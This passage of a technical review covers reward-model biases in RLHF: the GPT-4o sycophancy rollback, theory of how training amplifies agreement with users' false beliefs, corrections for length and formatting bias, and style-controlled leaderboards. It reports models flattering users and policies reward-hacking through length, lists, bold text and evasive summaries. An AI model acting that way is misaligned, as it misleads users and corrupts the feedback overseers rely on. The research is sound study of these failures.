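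In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, and that the GPT‑4o update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also included fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

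The update got through several kinds of test:

- Automated evaluations of the model's behaviour looked good, but none of those required for launch measured sycophancy.
- In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model.
- Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in its tone and style.

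OpenAI gave more weight to the quantitative results and went ahead with the launch. The user trial was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of evidence as the new reward signal. If users reward flattery in training, they will probably reward it in the trial too.

Afterwards, the company said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned to add an early-testing phase for volunteers and to emphasise users' long-term satisfaction more.

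These accounts are useful because companies rarely describe their reward signals. However, they are an early assessment by the company responsible, and OpenAI published no experiment that removed one change at a time. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are a plausible main cause, but nobody outside the company can tell how much they contributed compared with the other changes.

### How training amplifies agreement

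Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when optimisation against a reward model will increase sycophancy. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief and divide the possible answers into those that agree and those that correct. For the optimal policy under a KL penalty, written with beta as the weight of the penalty:

change in agreement rate = covariance(agreement, exp(reward / beta)) / average of exp(reward / beta)

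The covariance and the average are both over the starting model's answers to the prompt. Agreement increases exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average exp(reward / beta) than correcting ones. If the training is light (a large beta), comparing the average rewards of the two groups is enough.

Suppose annotators prefer agreement to correction 55% of the time, and the reward model learns only this preference. The score gap is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20, which at beta = 0.1 multiplies the odds of agreement by about 7.4. A starting model that agrees with the false claim 30% of the time would then agree 76% of the time, while one that agrees 1% of the time would reach only 7%. Training changes the behaviour most when the starting model already gives both answers fairly often.

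Under stronger training, average scores can wrongly predict whether agreement will increase, because the exponential gives the highest scores much more weight. If every agreeing answer scores 1, while nine in ten corrections score 0 and the tenth, an excellent one, scores 5, then agreeing answers have the higher average (1 against 0.5). Weak training (beta = 10) slightly increases agreement, but stronger training (beta = 1) reduces it because the excellent corrections have the most weight. Stronger training can also increase agreement when corrections have the higher average, if a few flattering answers score high enough.

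Shapira and colleagues show that, if the Bradley–Terry model fits people's choices, the average reward gap between agreeing and correcting answers has the same sign as the average log-odds that people prefer the agreeing answer. This average can be negative even when agreeing answers win most comparisons. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons, but their average log-odds is about −0.09, so the reward model would on average score them lower than corrections.

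To see how common the problem is, the researchers generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of several thousand prompts from the tests by Sharma and colleagues. They scored the answers with open reward models of 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. When the researchers then used best-of-N on a separate policy, sycophancy rose as N grew on those prompts and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

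The test of direction is more convincing than the 30–40% figure. The researchers produced one group of answers with instructions to support the user and the other with instructions to be accurate. They did not control for length or warmth, so some of the apparent preference for agreement may be a preference for an encouraging style. The reward models are also small and old by 2026 standards.

Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief:

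penalty = beta × ln(average of exp(reward / beta) for agreeing answers / the same average for correcting answers)

If the result is negative, the penalty is zero. In the 55% example, the penalty is 0.20, which cancels the unearned bonus and keeps agreement at 30%. Among policies that agree no more often than the starting model, the resulting policy is the closest in KL divergence to the one ordinary training would have produced. Answers within each group keep their relative probabilities, so the policy still learns which corrections are better.

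The guarantee is only that training will not make sycophancy worse, so the starting model's 30% is left unchanged. Computing a separate penalty for every prompt is impractical, so developers would have to use one penalty for all prompts, which holds agreement steady only on average. The most important limitation is that a person or a detector must recognise during training both that the user is wrong and that the answer agrees. Answers often agree by implication or selective framing, and a policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues did not train a policy with the penalty, but they cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-N.

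### Whether better annotators would cure it

The theory gives a strong argument for better labels. In this idealised setting, optimisation amplifies the preferences in the reward, whether they favour agreement or correction, and can't create new ones. If annotators in the earlier example preferred correction 55% of the time instead of 45%, training would lower the policy's rate of false agreement from 30% to about 5%, instead of raising it to 76%.

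Getting most annotators to prefer the correct answer is easy only when the error is obvious. The crowdworkers in the misconception test struggled with the hardest cases even though they had no stake in the user's belief. Sharma and colleagues suggest pooling more people's votes or giving labellers assistance. Pooling reduces random mistakes, but it doesn't help when most annotators share a misconception. Assistance, such as access to sources, seems more promising for factual questions.

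Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, since people who hold a false belief tend to prefer answers that share it. They haven't tested this, but a simple experiment would be to have a different person judge the answers. If they are right, the extra risk would apply to ratings from Anthropic's early crowdworkers, who judged replies in their own conversations, and from ChatGPT users who press the thumbs-up button.

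More accurate labels on ordinary answers also wouldn't necessarily correct the reward model's own errors. The theory assumes unlimited data and a reward model that fits people's preferences perfectly. Real reward models favour confidence scores that annotators hardly ever saw, and the one studied by Zhou and colleagues seems to have turned a mild dislike of hedging into a severe penalty.

Some sycophancy arises before any reward model is involved. Sharma and colleagues found it already present when Claude 2's reinforcement learning began. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 open checkpoints from five model families, at stages from the raw text predictor to the released assistant. The tendency to drop a correct answer when the user objects was largely absent from the raw models and present in every checkpoint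 that had further training. This training includes imitation of example answers as well as preference optimisation, so preference labels can't be the only cause. When the objection named an alternative answer, most of the further-trained models gave up high-confidence answers as often as low-confidence ones.

Another option is to replace human annotators. Shapira and colleagues see their analysis as support for feedback based on explicit rules or on other models, which might avoid human biases. But the three LLM judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested favored agreement more strongly than human annotators did, so replacing annotators with similar judges would strengthen that preference in the training labels.

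## The first corrections: penalties, separate length scores, ensembles and calibration

Better labels may not be enough to remove a bias, so researchers have also tried to correct the reward model or its scores. Most of the early corrections dealt with length, which is easy to measure.

### A fixed charge for length

The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount for every token or character:

adjusted reward = r − α × length

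At α = 0.001 per character, an answer 500 characters longer than another must score 0.5 higher to tie with it after the penalty. At β = 0.1, the penalty alone divides the longer answer's probability, relative to the shorter one's, by e⁵, or about 148.

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) applied this penalty to 33 open reward models and tested them on RewardBench. Scores rose by 2.18 points on average, with changes ranging from −1.76 to +5.97.

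One penalty coefficient can't suit every reward model, because reward models score on different scales. Eurus-RM-7B's scores run into the hundreds, so the penalty made no visible difference, and the rank correlation between length and score stayed at 0.31. For Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM, the correlation was already close to zero (−0.04), and the same penalty lowered it to −0.30, a clear bias toward short answers.

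The right coefficient can also change during training. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) point out in *ODIN* that the coefficient depends on how reward and length vary together, and that this relationship shifts as the policy's answers change. They also tried controlling length through the training settings. A stronger KL penalty stopped answers from growing but made them worse, because the policy stayed close to the starting model. Capping the reward helped only when they tuned the cap carefully.

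### ODIN's separate scores for quality and length

Chen and colleagues instead train the reward model to keep length out of its main score. Their reward model has two output layers, or heads, which use the same internal activations. One head gives a quality score Q and the other a length score L. The researchers add the two together and fit the sum to people's choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Q_A + L_A − Q_B − L_B)))

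They add a second loss, which separates the heads:

length loss = |correlation(Q, length)| − correlation(L, length)

This loss reaches its minimum of −1 when L rises linearly with length and Q is uncorrelated with it. L can then account for the labels' skew towards longer answers, leaving Q to explain the rest. Another term pushes the two heads' weights towards being orthogonal, so that they draw on different features. Setting Q's weights to zero would trivially satisfy these requirements, so the researchers normalise the weights. After training, they discard the length head and train the policy using only Q. Shen and colleagues had earlier used a small separate model in a similar way to absorb the length bias.

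Chen and colleagues trained ODIN on about 22,000 comparisons from the OpenAssistant project, starting from the open chat model Vicuna-7B. On test pairs, the rank correlation between response length and ODIN's score was 0.01, compared with 0.42 for an ordinary reward model. ODIN was slightly less accurate, at 69.2% compared with 70.1%.

They then trained policies with PPO and a simpler algorithm, and used GPT-4 to judge the answers. Because GPT-4 may favour long answers, they compared policies at similar average lengths. ODIN's policies did better than those trained with the ordinary reward model at every length from 210 tokens up, even though the researchers had used penalties and reward caps with the ordinary model. Eight students also preferred ODIN's answers at all three lengths tested.

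A reward model can still favour longer answers when its scores have almost no correlation with length. ODIN agreed with people 82.4% of the time when they had chosen the longer answer, but only 45.4% of the time when they had chosen the shorter one, where the ordinary reward model agreed 39.3% of the time. These figures imply that ODIN favoured the longer answer in about 73% of pairs. The ordinary reward model did so in about 78%, and the annotators in only 66%.

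One likely reason is that ODIN's length loss measures correlation across prompts, separately for chosen and rejected answers. It therefore doesn't directly stop Q from giving a higher score to the longer of two answers to the same prompt.

### Combining several reward models

Penalties and ODIN work only if the developer already knows which feature to remove. Ensembles don't require this knowledge. The developer trains several reward models and combines their scores, hoping that the models make different mistakes.

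Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores:

- **Mean:** the average score.
- **Worst case:** the lowest score.
- **Uncertainty-weighted:** the average score minus λ × the variance of the scores.

Suppose five reward models give answer A scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and all of them give answer B a score of 1.5. The mean ranks A above B, 2.0 to 1.5, because one model's mistake raises A's average. The worst-case rule ranks B first because A's lowest score is 1.0. The uncertainty-weighted rule also ranks B first, since the variance of A's scores is 4 and at λ = 0.5 A's score falls to 2.0 − 0.5 × 4 = 0.

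Coste and colleagues tested the rules with the gold-and-proxy design of Gao and colleagues, using ensembles of five small reward models that differed only in their random seeds. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators. Under best-of-N with N up to 12,500, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with flipped ones. The mean was the only rule that still led to overoptimization, and it did so only with flipped labels.

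Under PPO, the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules also needed a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, to prevent overoptimization. A single reward model needed a weight 20 times as large, which lowered the gold score.

This set-up favours ensembles because random flips don't lead every member to learn the same wrong rule, as a consistent human preference for long answers would. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used real human comparisons in *Helping or Herding?* and got less encouraging results.

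They pretrained five networks of each size from scratch and fine-tuned each one five times, producing 25 reward models per size and task. The models had nearly identical accuracy on familiar data. But when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 answers, their top-scoring answers differed more than half the time on both summaries and dialogue.

The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so a reward model can add any constant to all its scores for a prompt. This matters when scores from several models are combined. If one model adds 10, its score will probably never be the lowest, so the worst-case rule will not use it. To prevent this, the researchers added a small loss term that pulls the two scores in each training pair towards a sum of zero.

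The ensembles did improve best-of-N summarisation. At the largest model size, single reward models produced an average win rate of 85.3% over the starting policy. Ensembles of five models from one pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and ensembles of five from different runs raised it to 90%. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors. The researchers found more reward hacking in the policies trained with reinforcement learning when they used PaLM 2 as the judge, a general language model that hadn't been trained on the comparisons.

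### Errors that every member shares

Even the ensembles from different pretraining runs failed when all their members had the same bias. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, policy training against an ensemble raised the share of answers containing lists to about 50%, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained for factual consistency instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vaguer summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

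The formulas show why combining the scores didn't prevent this. If all five reward models give lists an undeserved bonus of 1, the average and the lowest score both rise by 1 and the variance stays the same, so all three rules pass the whole bonus on to the policy. Eisenstein and colleagues add that ensembles tend to underestimate their uncertainty about inputs far from the training data. A policy can move into a region where every member is wrong in the same way.

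Running several reward models also takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces this by putting three heads on one shared network, which reached gold scores similar to those of three separate models. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) averages the models' weights instead of their scores, so only one network has to run. This works because the models are fine-tuned from the same pretrained network, and such models tend to keep working when their weights are interpolated, whereas averaging unrelated networks usually produces a useless one.

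That requirement rules out combining members from different pretraining runs, which helped most in the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues. Both of the methods that need less compute use members that share a pretrained network, and a bias common to all of them should remain after either kind of averaging. *UMM-RM* (2025) extends this work with a reward model that merges several expert sub-networks.

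Huang and colleagues compared ensembles with a direct correction for length. They built each ensemble by averaging the scores of two models from a set of nine leading reward models. Correcting one model usually worked better than averaging its scores with another's, unless the other model was much stronger.

### Post-hoc calibration

The correction that Huang and colleagues used, post-hoc calibration, needs only a set of scored answers and no retraining. They treat each score as the sum of an underlying score and a bias that depends only on length. If the underlying scores have no average relationship with length, the average score at each length reveals the bias, and a developer can subtract it:

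calibrated score = r − score predicted from length

A straight-line version with four invented answers shows the effect:

| Length in tokens | Score | Score predicted from length | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| 300 | 1.8 | 2.0 | −0.2 |
| 400 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

The best-fitting line rises by 0.5 per 100 tokens. The longest answer scores clearly highest before calibration and ties with the 200-token answer afterwards. If all four were answers to the same prompt, training on the original scores would strongly favour the longest answer over the 200-token one, while training on the calibrated scores would favour neither.

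The relationship between length and score isn't linear in real reward models, so Huang and colleagues use local regression. For each answer, they take the scored answers closest to it in length, give the nearest ones the most weight, and fit a line to predict the answer's score. They then repeat the fit with less weight on outliers. Calibrating 300,000 scores takes about 30 seconds on one processor.

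On RewardBench, calibration raised the scores of the 33 reward models by an average of 2.93 points. Applying the fixed penalty before calibration increased the gain to 3.11. These gains are partly due to the benchmark itself, since the shorter answer is correct in 60% of RewardBench pairs. The average gain was largest when the researchers subtracted 1.4 times the predicted bias, which left the reward models with a slight preference for short answers.

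A better test is whether a reward model's rating of a language model changes when the language model follows an instruction to be brief or verbose. Huang and colleagues measured how much the language model's win rate varied under such instructions. Calibration reduced this measure from 37.8% to 11.8% for Eurus-RM-7B, while the fixed penalty left it unchanged.

They also trained policies. For each of about 60,000 prompts, they scored five answers and used the best and worst as a preference pair for DPO. These are the results for Llama 3 8B with one of the two reward models they tested:

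| Scores used to choose the pairs | Length-controlled win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 41.8% | 2,404 |
| Fixed length penalty | 50.0% | 1,989 |
| Calibrated | 51.4% | 1,867 |

The length-controlled win rate estimates how often a model would win if the two answers were equally long. Calibration beat the fixed penalty in all four combinations of language model and reward model, by 1.4 to 4.2 points, but in three of them the penalty alone achieved most of the improvement.

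Calibration can also make a reward model worse, because the regression pools answers to all prompts. In the earlier invented example with prompts A and B, the reward model scored the shorter answer to each prompt 0.2 higher, but pooled scores rose with length. The best line through those four answers rises by about 0.46 per 100 tokens. Subtracting it would widen the shorter answer's lead to 0.66. At beta = 0.1, the shorter answer's relative probability would rise by a factor of more than 700 instead of 7.4. Measuring scores and lengths relative to each prompt's average would avoid this in the straight-line case, but it requires several answers per prompt.

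Calibration can correct for any feature that a program can count. Correcting for headers, lists and bold text raised RewardBench scores by 1.86 points. Correcting for these and length together raised them by 2.58, less than correcting for length alone. Huang and colleagues suggest that the features overlap and that their method wrongly gave them equal importance. But Lamparth and colleagues later found that correcting for a single feature can redirect a policy towards other biases.

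### Learning the bias and removing it in training

Zhao and colleagues also estimate the bias from length, but they use the estimate to retrain the reward model. They call their method FiMi-RM. They first train an ordinary reward model, bias included. Next, they train a small network that receives only an answer's length and learns to predict the reward model's score. The two networks then take turns training, switching every eight steps, with this loss for the reward model:

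loss = preference loss + |correlation(r, score predicted from length)|

The reward model must still predict people's choices while making its scores uncorrelated with the small network's predictions. The small network then learns whatever relationship remains between the scores and length.

Fitting a curve matters because the length bonus levels off, at about 100 tokens in these experiments. A fixed penalty per token keeps lowering the score beyond that point, so it can overcorrect long answers.

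Zhao and colleagues tested reward models built on Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, using Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data:

| Reward model | Accuracy when people chose the longer answer | Accuracy when people chose the shorter answer | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 70.1% |
| Length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 70.5% |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 70.1% |
| FiMi-RM | 73.6% | 65.7% | 69.8% |

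FiMi-RM came closest to treating the two kinds of pair equally. The researchers then relabelled 8,000 pairs with each reward model and trained policies on them with DPO. Compared with the ordinary reward model, FiMi-RM reduced average answer length from 254 to 174 tokens and raised the length-controlled win rate from 58.6% to 62.2%, while ODIN reached 58.9%. The researchers didn't test PPO or compare FiMi-RM with the calibration method of Huang and colleagues, which can also fit a curved relationship between length and reward.

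Other methods act on the reward model's internal representation of an answer, before it produces a score. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, use causal regularisation. They sort answers into groups by length and add a penalty when the groups' representations have different distributions:

loss = preference loss + λ × distance between the groups' representations

If the distributions match, the final layer can't use the representation to tell long answers from short ones. This is a stricter condition than zero correlation between score and length. A reward model that favours medium-length answers over both short and long ones can have zero correlation even though its scores depend on length.

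*InfoRM*, by Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), uses an information bottleneck, which doesn't require the developer to name a feature. The reward model compresses each answer into a compact, noisy code and computes the score from that code. The loss includes a charge for the amount of information the code keeps about the answer:

loss = preference loss + weight × information kept

The penalty encourages the reward model to discard details that don't help it predict annotators' choices. This should work well against irrelevant details, but less well against biases in the labels. If annotators usually choose the longer answer, length helps predict their choices, so the model may keep information about length.

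### Correcting too much

ODIN, calibration and FiMi-RM all try to remove the relationship between length and score. That can be the wrong goal, because people sometimes prefer a longer answer for what it adds. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal correlation may not be zero.

For every 100 test pairs, FiMi-RM lost about four of the ordinary reward model's correct predictions where people had chosen the longer answer, and gained almost as many where they had chosen the shorter one. Zhao and colleagues argue that the ordinary model had got the lost pairs right only by using length as a shortcut. That is probably true of some pairs, but in others people may have wanted the extra detail. Length-controlled win rates can't distinguish these cases either, because they adjust for the judge's preference for long answers whether or not the extra text was useful.

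Huang and colleagues let developers multiply the predicted bias by a constant before subtracting it, so a constant of 0.5 removes half of it. But the same constant applies whether a user wants a one-line answer or a tutorial.

Bu and colleagues avoid this with their prompt analyser, which adjusts the reward to each prompt. A simplified version of the idea keeps both of ODIN's scores and lets the prompt set the weight on length:

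reward = Q + w(prompt) × L

Suppose a brief answer has Q = 1.0 and L = 0.2, and a detailed one has Q = 0.9 and L = 0.8. For a question about a date, w might be 0, and the brief answer would win 1.0 to 0.9. For a request for a tutorial, w might be 0.5, and the detailed answer would win 1.3 to 1.1. ODIN sets w to 0 for every prompt, so it would choose the brief answer both times.

Bu and colleagues report that their method reduced unnecessary verbosity and improved the overall quality of answers. The hard part is finding the right weight for each prompt. Many users don't say how long an answer they want, so the analyser has to infer it. If it learns from the same comparisons as the reward model, it may overestimate how much detail a particular prompt needs, because the annotators generally preferred long answers.

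## Formatting preferences and the benchmarks built to expose them, from 2024 onward

A policy can also raise its score by changing an answer's formatting. Bold text, bullet points and emojis add little length, so correcting for length alone may not remove their effect. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) measured how formatting affects the preferences of people, LLM judges and reward models, and how much training amplifies the effect.

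### Formats that people and models favour

Zhang and colleagues first examined about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous language models, and several datasets in which GPT-4 had picked the better answer. People and GPT-4 both tended to prefer longer answers and answers with bold text, lists, exclamation marks or an eager opening such as "Sure". The differences in people's votes were small. For example, 18.5% of the answers they preferred contained an exclamation mark, compared with 15.8% of those they rejected. GPT-4's preferences were usually stronger, and it also favoured emojis and links, which people did not.

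The skew was weaker in UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rated responses separately for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following. Zhang and colleagues suggest that asking about these specific qualities, rather than overall preference, reduced the influence of formatting.

To separate formatting from quality, the researchers then took answers that had a given format, removed only the format, and compared the two versions, using 200 pairs per format. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the formatted version more than 70% of the time for every format. Reward models varied much more. The table shows how often three of them gave the formatted version the higher score:

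| Reward model | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% | 28.5% | 64.5% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84% | 28% | 38% | 62% |
| ArmoRM | 98% | 50.5% | 55% | 34.5% | 27% |

OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX retrained to remove several other biases. Its preference for bold text is weaker than the original's, but its preference for lists is stronger. Huang and colleagues had found almost no correlation between length and score in the same model, so a reward model can pass a test for length bias and still strongly prefer lists.

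Zhang and colleagues treat any departure from 50% as a bias. That standard is too strict for lists, which can make an answer easier to read. People also preferred lists in the edited pairs of Bharadwaj and colleagues. A preference for formatting is harder to defend when it outweighs content. In one example, two answers correctly calculated the length of a building's shadow, and GPT-4 preferred the slightly more rigorous one. When the researchers put parts of the other answer in bold, GPT-4 preferred that one instead.

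### How little data it takes

To see how a reward model acquires such a preference, Zhang and colleagues removed every answer with bold text or lists from a set of UltraFeedback pairs. They then added a few pairs in which both answers had the same text but only the preferred one had the formatting. The original set had 71,600 pairs, so an addition of 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs.

| Share of added pairs | Preference for bold | Preference for lists |
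|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51% |
| 0.14% | 61% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66% | 74% |
| 0.7% | 88% | 77.5% |

So few pairs are enough probably because the two answers differ only in format, so the reward model can fit the label only by rewarding the format. The rest of the data contains no formatted answers that could offset this preference. The first row also shows a slight preference for bold text, even with no bold text in the preference data. That preference presumably came from the chat model on which the researchers built the reward model.

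Ordinary data can have the same effect without planted pairs. A reward model trained on the unfiltered UltraFeedback pairs preferred bold text 89% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time.

### How the preference grows in training

Zhang and colleagues then used the reward models to select and train policies. Under best-of-N, a reward model with both planted preferences raised the share of answers containing bold text from 42.8% to 51.9% as N grew, and the share containing lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. The chat model that generated these answers already used a lot of formatting.

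For policy training, they also used a starting model that almost never wrote in bold. They compared DPO on one fixed batch of its answers with PPO and with iterative DPO, which collects new answers from the updated policy between rounds:

| Policy | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
| DPO on a fixed batch | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
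| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% |

The starting model rarely used bold text, which helps explain the gap between the methods. The fixed batch had five answers per prompt. If bold text were equally likely on every prompt, only about 2% of prompts would have a bold answer among the five, so few training pairs could reward it. Iterative DPO and PPO keep sampling from the policy as it changes, so as bold text becomes more common, the reward model has more bold answers to reward.

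The planted pairs may not have caused all of this growth. Other researchers trained an open model from the same starting point with iterative DPO but without these pairs, and it used bold text in 41.5% of its answers.

The win rates in the table rose along with the amount of formatting. They come from a GPT-4 judge and are adjusted for length but not for bold text or lists, so part of the improvement may reflect the judge's preference for formatting. Some of it is probably real, since training changed more than the formatting.

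Removing formatted answers from the training data corrected the bias but required deleting 57% of the pairs, and accuracy on the harder chat questions in RewardBench fell from 71.4% to 64.4%. Zhang and colleagues got better results by adapting ODIN, which trains separate scores for quality and length. They replaced length with the number of bold words or list items.

Every answer has a length, but many training batches contain no bold text, which makes ODIN's correlation term unstable. The researchers therefore grouped pairs with formatted answers together and skipped the term in batches without formatting. Preference for bold text fell to 50.5% and preference for lists to 53%, while accuracy on the harder chat questions was 72.8%. The researchers used a corrected reward model to re-rank existing language models but didn't train a policy with it.

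### Taking style out of leaderboards

Language models can also climb leaderboards by producing the style that voters or judges like. AlpacaEval uses a GPT-4 Turbo judge to compare each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that the win rate was easy to manipulate. The baseline model itself won 22.9% of comparisons when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be detailed.

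Their correction, the source of the length-controlled win rates in several earlier experiments, is a logistic regression on the judge's preferences:

P(model beats baseline) = logistic(θ_m − θ_b + φ × tanh(length difference / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ)

The logistic function is the one used in the Bradley–Terry model. The θ terms are the overall strengths of the model and the baseline. In the middle term, s is the standard deviation of the length differences, and φ measures how much length affects the judge's preference. The tanh function flattens out, so going from one to two standard deviations of extra length raises its value only from 0.76 to 0.96. The last term accounts for the difficulty of the instruction, γ, which may affect the model and the baseline differently.

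Dubois and colleagues calculate the length-controlled win rate by setting the length difference to zero and averaging the predicted probabilities. Suppose a model is as strong as the baseline, its answers are one standard deviation longer, and the length coefficient φ is 1. The judge would prefer it about 68% of the time, but its length-controlled win rate would be 50%.

This correction narrowed the range of the baseline's win rate under concise and detailed instructions to 41.9–51.6%. A June 2023 version of GPT-4 that wrote short answers rose 20 places in the rankings as its win rate went from 15.8% to 30.2%, while Guanaco-13B, an open model, fell 12 places.

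The correction created a new way to cheat, because a developer could cut a model's bad answers down to a few characters and the regression would attribute the losses to their length. GPT-4 outputs truncated this way had a raw win rate of 3.7% but a corrected rate of 25.9%. Penalizing large values of the length coefficient φ lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%, which was still above the raw rate.

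Dubois and colleagues also report that the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's rose from 0.94 to 0.98. This supports the method only moderately, because the Arena's ranking at the time also reflected its voters' stylistic preferences.

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) applied the same idea to those votes. The Arena already estimated each model's strength with a Bradley–Terry regression over all its comparisons. LMSYS, the organisation that ran it, added a term for each of four features, namely the length of an answer and its number of headers, bold elements and lists:

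P(A beats B) = logistic(strength_A − strength_B + sum of γ × style difference)

style difference = normalised (feature_A − feature_B) / (feature_A + feature_B)

Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by about 0.02 before normalisation, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33.

Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. Between two equally strong models, one normalised unit of extra length therefore gives a model a 56% chance of winning, while one unit of extra bold text gives it a 50.5% chance. Without length in the regression, the coefficient for lists was 0.111, so most of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for the longer answers that contained them. People's preference for bold text was much weaker than that of the reward models, which almost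 always chose it in edited pairs, although the two measurements aren't on the same scale.

Adjusting for these small effects still changed the ranking because many models had similar scores. GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. LMSYS acknowledges that the analysis is observational, so the regression may treat some useful length as style and subtract its effect.

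Arena's *Sentiment Control* later also adjusted for the number of emojis and the tone of the answer, which a language model classified on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. With these adjustments, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones slightly more than half the time, probably because some users had asked the model to insult them, so tone is sometimes part of what the user wanted.

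Arena has kept adding correction terms to its ranking as it finds new biases. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, on 12 May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons between two models. It found that these votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same organisation as the model that wrote the earlier turns, and it added a term for each bias. These corrections change the ranking but not the votes, so a developer who trains a reward model on the raw votes still has to deal with their biases.

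### From RewardBench to tests of style

RewardBench (2024) tests reward models on fixed pairs of answers, one of which is known to be better. The pairs are divided into ordinary chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. A simple pair might be "7 × 8 = 56" and "7 × 8 = 54". The score is the share of pairs in which the better answer gets the higher reward. Like other early tests of reward models, RewardBench wasn't designed to detect stylistic bias.

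Zhang and colleagues found that in every RewardBench category, fewer than 1.5% of pairs have bold text in only one of the two answers. A reward model that let bold text decide every such pair would therefore lose less than 1.5 points. In the ordinary chat category, the bold answer was always the better one in these pairs, so the bias could only raise the model's score. A bias towards longer answers would lower the score, because the shorter answer is the better one in most RewardBench pairs.

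RM-Bench is designed to separate content from style. It presents correct and incorrect answers in plain and elaborate versions and compares them in every combination. Suppose the question is how many legs a spider has. The plain correct answer is "Eight", and the elaborate wrong answer has a heading, a bulleted list and the number six. An invented reward model that gives 1.0 for being correct and 1.5 for elaborate style would score the combinations like this:

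| Correct answer | Wrong answer | Scores | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elaborate | Plain | 2.5 and 0 | Correct answer |
| Plain | Plain | 1.0 and 0 | Correct answer |
| Elaborate | Elaborate | 2.5 and 1.5 | Correct answer |
| Plain | Elaborate | 1.0 and 1.5 | Wrong answer |

The reward model's overall accuracy is 75%, but its accuracy is zero when style favours the wrong answer. Such cases make up the "hard" part of RM-Bench. Comparing accuracy on them with accuracy on pairs whose styles match shows how much the model's ranking depends on style.

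Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, tested five open reward models on these hard pairs. They also built a second test from Chatbot Arena votes, using pairs in which style conflicts with people's choice:

| Reward model | RM-Bench, hard pairs | Arena, style-conflict pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 60.0% | 22.9% |
| InternLM2-7B | 58.3% | 50.7% |
| GRM-8B | 50.9% | 34.1% |
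| GRM-3B | 48.9% | 36.2% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 44.6% | 20.3% |

Guessing would give 50% on either test, so the best of these models is only ten points above chance on the hard pairs. That model is also the smallest, with 1.7 billion parameters, so size alone doesn't protect against the bias.

Selecting pairs by how people voted can itself lower a reward model's measured accuracy, so the Arena figures can't be read in the same way, though they look worse. Suppose people choose the more elaborate of two otherwise similar answers 60% of the time. A reward model that always predicts the majority's choice would be right on 60% of all pairs, but on none of the pairs in which the voter chose the plain answer. RM-Bench avoids this problem because its correct answers don't depend on votes. This may partly explain why the Skywork model comes first on one test and second to last on the other.

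### Rewording, ties and deliberate exploits

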